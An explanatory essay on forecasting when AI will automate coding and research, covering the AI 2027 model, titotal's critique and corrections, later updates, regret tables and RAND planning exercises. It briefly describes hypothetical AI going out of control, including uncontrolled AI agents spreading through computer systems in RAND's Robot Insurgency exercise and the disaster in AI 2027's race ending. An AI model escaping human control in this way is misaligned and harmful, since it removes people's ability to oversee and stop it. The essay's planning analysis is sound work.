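The simpler version, time-horizon extension, worked roughly like the first table. It gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant, and a 10% chance that they would lengthen. It then added time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and shortened the total to account for AI helping with AI research along the way. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027.

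The other version, benchmarks-and-gaps, started with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then when AI's time horizon would reach month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic feedback. Finally, they estimated how long it would take to close a series of gaps between such projects and real work. Lifland's median under this version was December 2028.

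### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both versions after going through the write-up and the code.

Much of the criticism was about the accelerating curve. The model's central estimate for the first doubling of the time horizon is 4.5 months, and each later doubling is 10% shorter than the last, so an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon by about the start of 2029. titotal fitted this curve and a gentler accelerating one to METR's data, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

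On this curve, the arrival date also barely depends on how capable AI is today. If the current horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, AI would need about 36 extra doublings to reach Jurkovic's 1.5 months. Those doublings would add more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but only about 15 months on the accelerating curve. titotal reported that someone ran the full simulation with the nanosecond figure and still got a most likely date in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

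titotal also thought the model was far too complicated for the evidence. METR had 11 data points, while the simpler version had about nine parameters and the other several more. Nobody had checked whether the model could reproduce the past. When titotal ran it backwards, it gave AI research in 2022 a speed of 0.6, where 1 was supposed to mean research without AI. AI tools would have had to slow research down by 40%, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped it up by 3% to 30%. In benchmarks-and-gaps, the forecasters had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that they had entered by hand.

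titotal's last complaint was about presentation. The *AI 2027* website had a graph of time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in 2027, and members of the team had compared new AI systems with it on social media, but the graph didn't come from the model. titotal argued that a vivid story combined with charts and code would lead casual readers to think the dates rested on solid extrapolation.

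### What the authors accepted

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* later answered in detail:

| titotal's point | The authors' answer | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI speed-up is impossible when run backwards | Accepted as a coding error | Corrected the formula, which moved the median nine months later |
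| The accelerating curve gets too much weight | Rejected, though they admitted that their reasoning had been underdeveloped and one argument was wrong | Kept the curve, and would now give it more than 45% |
| The starting horizon hardly matters | Rejected | Nothing |
| The model is too complicated | Rejected | Nothing on this ground |
| The RE-Bench fit doesn't feed into the simulation | Accepted that the write-up was unclear | Clarified it |
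| The website graph isn't from the model | Accepted | Added real model runs and a note |
| The work looks more rigorous than it is | Mostly rejected | Added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition |

The coding error shows how much can depend on one line of a model. Lifland estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. The program had to fill in the values between, and for the halfway point it used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the amount above 1, which is what AI adds. That amount grows from 0.1 to 7.5, and the geometric mean of those is 0.87, so the halfway speed should have been 1.87.

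As a simplified example, suppose a superhuman coder would take 60 months to develop without help from AI, half of the progress needed comes from better algorithms, and AI speeds up only that half. The faulty formula gives a wait of 31 months, and the correct one gives 39.

Other corrections pushed the forecast back further. AI Futures Project fixed the problems found by titotal and another outside reviewer, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of its own. The simpler version of the model then gave a median date of November 2029 for a superhuman coder, 55 months after publication rather than 28. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

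The group calls corrections like this normal in a young field and cites an earlier model by Tom Davidson, where fixing an error moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair defence of publishing early, but it also means readers should expect errors of several years in any new model.

The group makes two arguments for the accelerating curve. The first is that an AI that could do everything expert humans can, at least 80% of the time, would succeed at tasks of any length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if AI ever gets there, the growth must become faster than that. The second is that very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has those skills, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one minute to two.

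Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double steadily until it reached a year, then grow much faster. Lifland's intuitions partly support this. He estimated how hard various doublings would be before checking what his answers implied for the model. By his estimates, each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones, though he didn't consider this strong evidence.

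The group has a better answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. On a curve adjusted this way, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. A forecaster who revises the current horizon should therefore reconsider the doubling time as well.

titotal proposed no rival model, and instead advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. That is probably right for the forecasters, who can see which parts they guessed. It is less clear for readers, who may trust a guess more after a computer has processed it.

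### A new model and later dates

In December 2025 the group replaced both versions with a single model that covers the progression from automated coding through automated research to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had.

The main measure of progress in the new model is effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The forecaster uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the model estimates when a leading company will have that much.

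The group attributes the later dates in significant part to assuming smaller speed-ups in research before coding is fully automated. In the simplified calculation above, the wait ranged from 31 to 60 months depending on the size of these speed-ups. Early speed-ups matter so much because they bring forward the later, larger ones. The forecast could therefore move by years without any slowdown in AI progress.

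New inputs soon moved the dates the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

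Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings, which at four months each would bring the forecast date forward by about six months. This part of the change came from his impression of the model rather than from METR's data, though experience with a new system is legitimate evidence.

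### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

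Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. A simple version of the method needs three numbers, given here with Kokotajlo's estimates:

- Current uplift: 2
- Doubling time of the amount above 1: 5 months
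- Uplift from an automated coder: 20

The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

The evidence for the current uplift is weak. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate the uplift.

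The surveys also suggest that uplift is growing very fast. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's group adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the latest Anthropic model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo himself chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same proportion, but if they have become more enthusiastic, some of the reported growth may not be real.

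The other alternative uses AI companies' revenue. Its advantage is that customers have to pay for the product, whereas an engineer can report a speed-up that never happened. In April, Kokotajlo and his co-authors noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, even a tenfold error in estimating the revenue an automated coder would bring in moves the date by only one year. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same error would move the date by about two years. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and customers outside software, so it is a rather indirect measure of whether AI can replace programmers.

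Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave quite similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend entirely on the time horizon. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and could see the results. The methods also feed into the same larger model, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the parts they share.

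### How to review a timelines model

A reviewer should start by changing one input at a time, across the range that informed people find plausible. For the three-number uplift model, this gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4, from the Anthropic survey | September 2027 |
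| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The months are for comparison and are not forecasts. The required uplift matters much less than the current uplift, so measuring the current uplift more accurately would be more useful than further debate about the required one. Some inputs should also change together. For example, someone who believes the Anthropic survey might accept both the uplift of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time, which would bring the date forward to May 2027.

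The same exercise on the full AI Futures Model gives a much wider spread. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. One of them, which controls whether horizon doublings get easier, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecast that depends this heavily on one debatable number should give the date for several values of that number.

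Reviewers should also try curves with other shapes, because changing a curve's inputs won't fix a bad shape. titotal drew six possible paths for the time horizon, without endorsing any. Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate reached Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. At the faster recent rate, the dates were mid-2027 and mid-2029. *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central estimates, reached his requirement in mid-2026. A curve that levelled off never reached either requirement.

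The mid-2026 date has passed, and in August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors were still forecasting the automated coder's arrival. That path has therefore failed, but the failure doesn't show whether the curve was wrong or the requirement was too low.

The next check is to test the model on past data. AI Futures Project admits that doing this before publishing would have exposed its coding error. After the correction, the accelerating curve matched METR's earlier results fairly well, but the group attributes much of this to luck. It also warns against relying too heavily on such tests, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks.

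A harder test is to hide the most recent year of data, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden year. With so few data points, the test can expose a bad model but can't prove that a model is good.

The uplift model can't start from some past results. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025. Their uplift was below 1, so the amount above 1, which the model doubles, was negative, and doubling keeps it negative. The developers may have needed more time to learn the tools, and the tools have improved since.

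Finally, a forecast should show how much models and forecasters disagree, as well as how uncertain each of them is. In August 2026 the three authors of the uplift update gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
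| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are a little over two years apart, but the 90% dates differ by 40 years. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland put the chance of that at only slightly better than even. They work together and use the same model, yet publishing only one of their intervals would hide a major disagreement. All three forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

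The reviewer should then add models from other groups. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. This is a different milestone from the automated coder, so the reviewer should label its date and list it beside the others, without averaging them.

### Which signals deserve more trust

Some of the evidence behind these models is much firmer than the dates they produce. Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of signal:

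| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Continued gains from scaling up models | Medium | The pattern may break if training methods change |
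| Specific timeline predictions | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how quickly businesses will adopt AI |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. A high rating for computing power means planners can trust estimates of how much of it exists, but they still can't work out from those estimates when AI will replace programmers.

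The high rating for earlier forecasts seems too generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues disclose that the drafts contained false citations, outdated facts and claims worded more strongly than in their sources. They say they corrected these errors and found no consistent bias, though they considered whether the models shared blind spots. The ratings may still be right, but they are judgements made without a formula, so other researchers should rate the signals themselves before anyone treats the table as a standard.

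Sarma and colleagues want funders to support independent replication of influential models, rival models built on different assumptions, and teams assigned to find where a forecast would fail. The experience with *AI 2027* supports their case. titotal did the review in their spare time, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for work that helped to nearly double the model's estimated wait.

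## Comparing decisions across the branches

Governments and companies have to prepare for AI before anyone knows which forecast is right. Robust decision making, a method developed by analysts at RAND, starts with a proposed policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail, whereas the usual approach is to choose the best policy for the most likely future.

Lempert and Popper date the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Meanwhile, Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, was asking how imperfect computer models could help people prepare for a war unlike the last one.

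### Starting from the policy

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the usual approach "predict-then-act". They accept that it works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When predictions aren't, people either argue about the forecast and never discuss the policy, or choose a policy that fails because the forecast was wrong.

Robust decision making has four steps, which the participants repeat until they are satisfied:

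1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They amend the plan to deal with those conditions and check whether the amendment is worth its cost.

Comparing decisions across the branches should produce a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

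Lempert and colleagues describe a Southern California water agency whose 2005 long-range plan did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, varying six uncertain quantities. In 120 of those futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

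The agency then compared ways to amend the plan. One version kept the same early investments, but the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. This cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage cut it to 25, and the agency chose this version. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been much harder to carry out. Most of the benefit came from watching for signposts and being ready to respond, which cost little at the start.

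RAND also used the method to study the US government's guarantee for terrorism insurance, which was up for renewal in Congress in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100% and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. Legislators couldn't predict how much compensation a future Congress would give, but they could judge whether it was likely to give none. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though this is RAND's own assessment.

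Governments' future behaviour is just as hard to predict in AI scenarios, and a planner can use the same approach without a computer. The education ministry in the earlier example could take its proposed five-year contract for AI tutors and ask three questions:

- Will free models catch up with the company's?
- Will the US government cut off foreign access?
- Will parents and teachers force the tutors out of schools?

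The three yes-or-no answers give eight possible futures, and the contract works well only in the one where all three are no. The ministry could instead sign a one-year renewable contract that lets it leave early and move pupils' records to another supplier. It could then switch to a free model if one became good enough, or leave if schools rejected the tutors. This contract would still fail if access ended while schools wanted the tutors and free models were poor. To prepare for that case, the ministry could keep ordinary lesson plans up to date.

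### Counting futures without weighing them

In the water example, the drop from 120 failures to 25 would mean that the chance of failure fell from 60% to 12.5% only if all 200 futures were equally likely. For the education ministry, the one future in which the original contract works could be more likely than the other seven combined.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust decision making relies on hidden probabilities of this kind. The method's developers often avoid giving futures probabilities because they think the evidence is too weak. But someone who prefers a plan because it succeeds in more futures seems to give each future equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why people should settle for an acceptable result when they could look for the best one that is still robust. They found no rule for how good a result must be to count as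 acceptable, and presume that each user decides.

The objection about equal weights is a good reason not to rank plans by the number of futures they survive, but a much weaker reason not to look for what the failures have in common. The water agency learned to worry about three conditions occurring together, and that finding would still be useful if the 200 futures were not equally likely.

Analysts can also wait until the end of the analysis to consider probabilities. In an early study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of a tax and subsidies for clean technology. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures, then asked how likely certain conditions had to be for the combination to be better. The combination was better if serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. A policymaker could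 use that result without knowing either probability exactly.

### A regret table

The same approach works with a small table. Suppose a government agency is deciding how to prepare for AI that can automate AI research. It has three branches, in which progress is fast, medium or slow, and three policies: wait, prepare in stages, or prepare as fully as possible now. The numbers below are invented losses, including the cost of preparation, so lower is better. Each number in brackets is the **regret**, how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that branch.

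| Policy | Fast | Medium | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 (70) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Staged preparation | 50 (20) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | **20** |
| All-out preparation | 30 (0) | 25 (10) | 30 (30) | 30 |

Staged preparation has the lowest maximum regret. It is the best policy only in the medium branch, but it is never more than 20 worse than the best policy in any branch.

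Planning only for the most likely future can give a much worse result than weighing all the branches. Suppose the agency gives the fast branch a 35% chance, the medium branch 25% and the slow branch 40%. The slow branch is the most likely, and waiting is the best policy for it. But the expected loss from waiting, the average of its losses weighted by these probabilities, is 45, compared with about 29 for all-out preparation and 23 for staged preparation.

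The agency may not need exact probabilities, however. Suppose it fixes the chance of the medium branch at 40% and calls the chance of the fast branch p. The slow branch then has a chance of 0.6 − p, and the expected losses are:

- **Waiting:** 100p + 40 × 0.4 = 100p + 16
- **Staged preparation:** 50p + 15 × 0.4 + 5 × (0.6 − p) = 45p + 9
- **All-out preparation:** 30p + 25 × 0.4 + 30 × (0.6 − p) = 28

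Staged preparation always beats waiting here. It also beats all-out preparation as long as p, the probability of the fast branch, is below about 42%, the point where 45p + 9 reaches 28. This threshold rises to 49% if the medium branch has a 20% chance instead, and falls to 36% if it has a 60% chance. So two officials who give the fast branch a 5% and a 35% chance can both support staged preparation without agreeing on dates.

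A threshold can't settle which policy to choose when credible forecasts fall on both sides of it. Suppose the agency defines the fast branch as the arrival of an automated coder by the end of 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of that at slightly over 50%, while Lifland's forecast implied a chance well below 42%. The agency would choose a different policy depending on which forecast it used, so it would be worth paying for better evidence.

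People may also disagree about the losses. If staged preparation would lose 80 in the fast branch instead of 50, the threshold drops from 42% to about 25%, and all-out preparation has the smallest maximum regret. An agency that spends months on the probabilities but quickly guesses the losses is probably dividing its time badly. To decide how many people to hire for staged preparation, the agency would also have to estimate how the losses change with each extra person.

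Choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret also has a flaw, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone adds an immediate ban on advanced AI, with losses of 5, 60 and 60. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule wouldn't select it. But the ban lowers the best possible loss in the fast branch from 30 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation from 20 to 45. All-out preparation still has a largest regret of 30, so the rule now selects it, although neither policy has changed. The expected losses of the original three policies stay the same, which is a good reason to calculate both measures.

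### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies into those that are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives and those that make sense only on a particular timeline. Their examples include:

| Policy | Timeline on which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Government experts who can evaluate AI systems | Any |
| Ways to track what AI can do | Any |
| Forums for international coordination | Any |
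| Safety research at AI companies | Any |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Short |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers | Long |

The policies meant for any timeline mostly build skills and institutions, which would still be useful if a different kind of AI replaced today's models. But some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of these preparations would not be ready by then. They recommend starting immediately and prioritizing what can be done quickly.

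Different parts of a policy may also need to start at different times. A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it pays for retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to set up. The government therefore has to build them before it knows whether it will need them.

They also recommend supporting American AI research, computing infrastructure and training continuously, whatever the timeline. Stopping and starting such programmes is wasteful, but this recommendation is less convincing because a policy that works on any timeline may still fail in some branches. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, faster American progress helps cause the disaster. The value of speeding up AI depends on both when it arrives and whether people can control it.

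Other groups have looked for policies that don't depend on a date. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting, attended by two members of Congress, that considered "no regrets" actions the US government could take against AI misuse, proliferation and loss of control. The participants broadly agreed that AI posed serious risks, despite uncertain timelines and disagreement about what AGI meant. "Low regrets" would be a more accurate term, because people and money always have other uses. In a regret table, an action has zero regret only if no other option does better in any branch, and even staged preparation doesn't meet that standard.

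Google DeepMind takes a similar approach to its own research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including very capable AGI before 2030. It distinguishes "anytime" safety measures, which a developer can apply whenever it needs them, from more fundamental research that could take many years but might make AI safer in the end. Developers need an anytime approach in case AGI comes soon, but this doesn't mean they should drop the slower research.

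Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that countries will race towards AGI because they expect the winner to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the US to be able to avoid disaster whatever path AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

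This would be useful whether AGI came soon or late, and it doesn't require agreement with China. But Frelinger and Mueller mainly want to prevent war and disruption. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the disaster follows a peace deal, so a government that finds that ending plausible would need other measures as well.

### The costs of preparing too early and too late

People often argue for preparing now because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides.

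If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials could respond with rushed, inconsistent rules. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will still have useful experts and better ways to test AI.

On the other hand, money and staff assigned to a speculative danger can't be used for present problems. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, make it harder to develop open models, prevent people from using AI for defence, and stop valuable research. People easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that never happened, whereas an AI disaster would be obvious. Sarma and colleagues add that people can justify almost any amount of spending by appealing to a possible catastrophe.

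Both sides can put their concerns into the regret table. Someone who thinks early regulation is very harmful might raise the loss from all-out preparation in the slow branch from 30 to 80. If the medium branch has a 40% chance, all-out preparation would then be justified only if the fast branch had a chance of at least about 52%, up from 42%. Staged preparation would still beat waiting, so this concern is an argument against all-out preparation but not against preparing at all.

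Sarma and colleagues say that governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when making security decisions, because missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than building a testing programme too soon. That seems right for testing, which is fairly cheap and easy to stop. The argument would be weaker for a ban on open models, because the ban could do lasting harm if the danger turned out to be far away.

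### Acting on a flawed forecast

titotal objected to people basing major decisions on the *AI 2027* timelines model. Besides advising plans that could survive extreme uncertainty, they warned against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast were badly wrong.

In a published reply, a writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but disagreed with this advice. The writer argued that most people are doing almost nothing about AI, so those who changed their plans after reading *AI 2027* were probably more sensible than the majority. In the writer's view, doing nothing is also a bet that AI won't change much, and the people making changes were mostly taking reasonable precautions, such as saving less for a few years, putting off having children, or leaving university to work on AI safety.

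These examples are less safe than the reply suggests. Someone who saves less can probably catch up, but someone who puts off having children may lose the chance. A robust plan for an individual should depend heavily on how easily they can reverse it.

The reply is stronger on AI governance, where a robust plan may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join a state government or work with the current administration immediately. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. Splitting time between the two could leave a person badly prepared for both. The writer also acknowledges that acting early is risky, because people who work on AI policy could lose credibility if AGI doesn't arrive as predicted.

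In the regret table, if staged preparation isn't an option and the medium branch stays at 40%, all-out preparation beats waiting once the chance of the fast branch passes 12%. Someone without that middle option therefore has to judge how likely fast progress is. A commenter on titotal's essay similarly argued that it is hard to follow a plan that is robust to extreme uncertainty without at least a vague idea of how likely the different possibilities are.

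Another commenter replied that a bad model can be worse than none. They pointed to the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and to an influential paper on government debt that became much less convincing after other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases, the numbers gave a weak argument more authority than it deserved.

Whether a flawed model is good enough depends on the decision. Corrections to the simpler *AI 2027* model cut its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. If that event defined the fast branch, the error would not affect a choice between waiting and all-out preparation, because both estimates are well above the 12% threshold for that choice. But it would change the choice between staged and all-out preparation, because the 42% threshold lies between the two estimates.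 People who use a model should therefore compare its likely errors with the distance between its estimate and their threshold.

### Rehearsing a decision

A table covers only the options and uncertainties the planner has listed, which may leave out important ones. Exercises in which people act out a decision can reveal what is missing. *AI 2027* used them to make its story more realistic, while RAND's Day After AGI exercises are meant to show what a government would need in a crisis.

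Predd and colleagues designed these exercises on the assumption that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they ask what participants are trying to find out, what capabilities they wish they had, and what response plans somebody should have written.

Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers and experience. They don't have to prepare. In many sessions they play senior members of the National Security Council. They receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In a second turn, they receive new information. Notetakers record the discussion.

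RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

Predd and colleagues report that participants first had to decide whether to believe that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company had already reached it. They also discussed what was holding American companies back. They often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposals involved giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

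Participants disagreed most about what being first to build AGI would mean. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a major advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Participants who were more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

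A more precise arrival date wouldn't settle this disagreement. In a regret table, the participants would need to add branches for whether the first country keeps its advantage and whether AGI is safe. But all of them would benefit from a government that could check technical claims quickly and had an agreed way to work with AI companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same kinds of capability regardless of the timeline.

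The Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times, showed how uncertainty can leave decision-makers with no good response. Participants faced a massive cyberattack without knowing who was behind it, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. In the second turn, they learned that the cause was uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems. Many participants thought that by then it might be almost impossible to respond effectively. They wanted the government to prepare for such a crisis by developing secure communications and backup systems, a way to identify the attacker quickly, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

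RAND has repeated the format many times. In 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and described their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. In a later scenario in the series started by Predd and colleagues, 119 participants in ten exercises dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create.

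Intelligence Rising is a separate game about how AI might develop. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races to develop AI made the simulated world less stable, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. They also thought the game effectively showed participants how complex and uncertain AI governance is.

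### What games cannot show

Planners can't use games to estimate how likely a crisis is. RAND's designers decided that China would aim for AGI within 12 months, so repeating the exercise 100 times would provide no evidence about whether China could reach it that soon. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the potential for rapid, transformative AI progress among their insights, but this is weak evidence about the real world because a game's rules partly determine how fast its technology advances.

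The exercises also don't show whether a policy would work. RAND writes both turns of a Day After exercise in advance, so a good recommendation in the first turn can't prevent the crisis in the second. A two-hour discussion leaves out much of what makes real decisions difficult, such as budgets, lawyers, exhaustion and the fear of being blamed. Participants can say they would bypass normal procedures without facing the people who would object.

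The small number of runs is another limit. If the groups in six runs all chose the same response, the result would be consistent with only about 61% of such groups making that choice, because all six would then still choose it about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Even this assumes that the groups are independent and typical of the people RAND might invite. Real officials might also behave differently from people playing them. Predd and colleagues say they will need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best.

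A more informative design would compare groups with different tools. For example, RAND could give half of the Robot Insurgency groups a written response plan and see whether they decided faster or missed fewer important steps. Independent experts could score the recommendations without knowing which groups had the plan. This would show whether the plan improved decisions in the exercise, though only a real incident would show whether those decisions stopped the AI.

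## Setting signposts and triggers

The Southern California water agency that RAND advised tied its later investments to the gap between supply and demand instead of to a fixed year. Similarly, instead of planning to isolate coding agents by January 2028, an AI planner can plan to start when an independent tester finds that AI completes eight-hour software tasks half the time. The start date then adjusts if AI progresses faster or slower than forecast.

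A **signpost** is the measure to watch, here the length of the tasks. A **trigger** is the value of that measure at which an action or a review is due. A usable trigger specifies the measure, its publisher, the value, the action and the person who has to take it.

### Plans that wait for a condition

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. They start from an existing plan and ask what has to stay true for it to work:

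1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would need major changes without them) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime).
3. Choose signposts that would show one of them starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the failure less likely.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for it anyway.

For the education ministry considering AI tutors, continued access to foreign AI is a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption. A draft American rule on AI exports would be a signpost, lobbying for an exemption would be a shaping action, and keeping ordinary lesson plans up to date would be a hedge.

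In their 2013 work on Dutch water policy, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added a sequence of actions, an approach they called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Every action has a tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer works. Planners work out which actions could take over at each tipping point and draw the possible routes like an underground map. A dyke that can handle 50 centimetres of sea-level rise needs a successor when the sea has risen that far, whether that happens in 2050 or 2090, so scenarios with different dates can use the same map.

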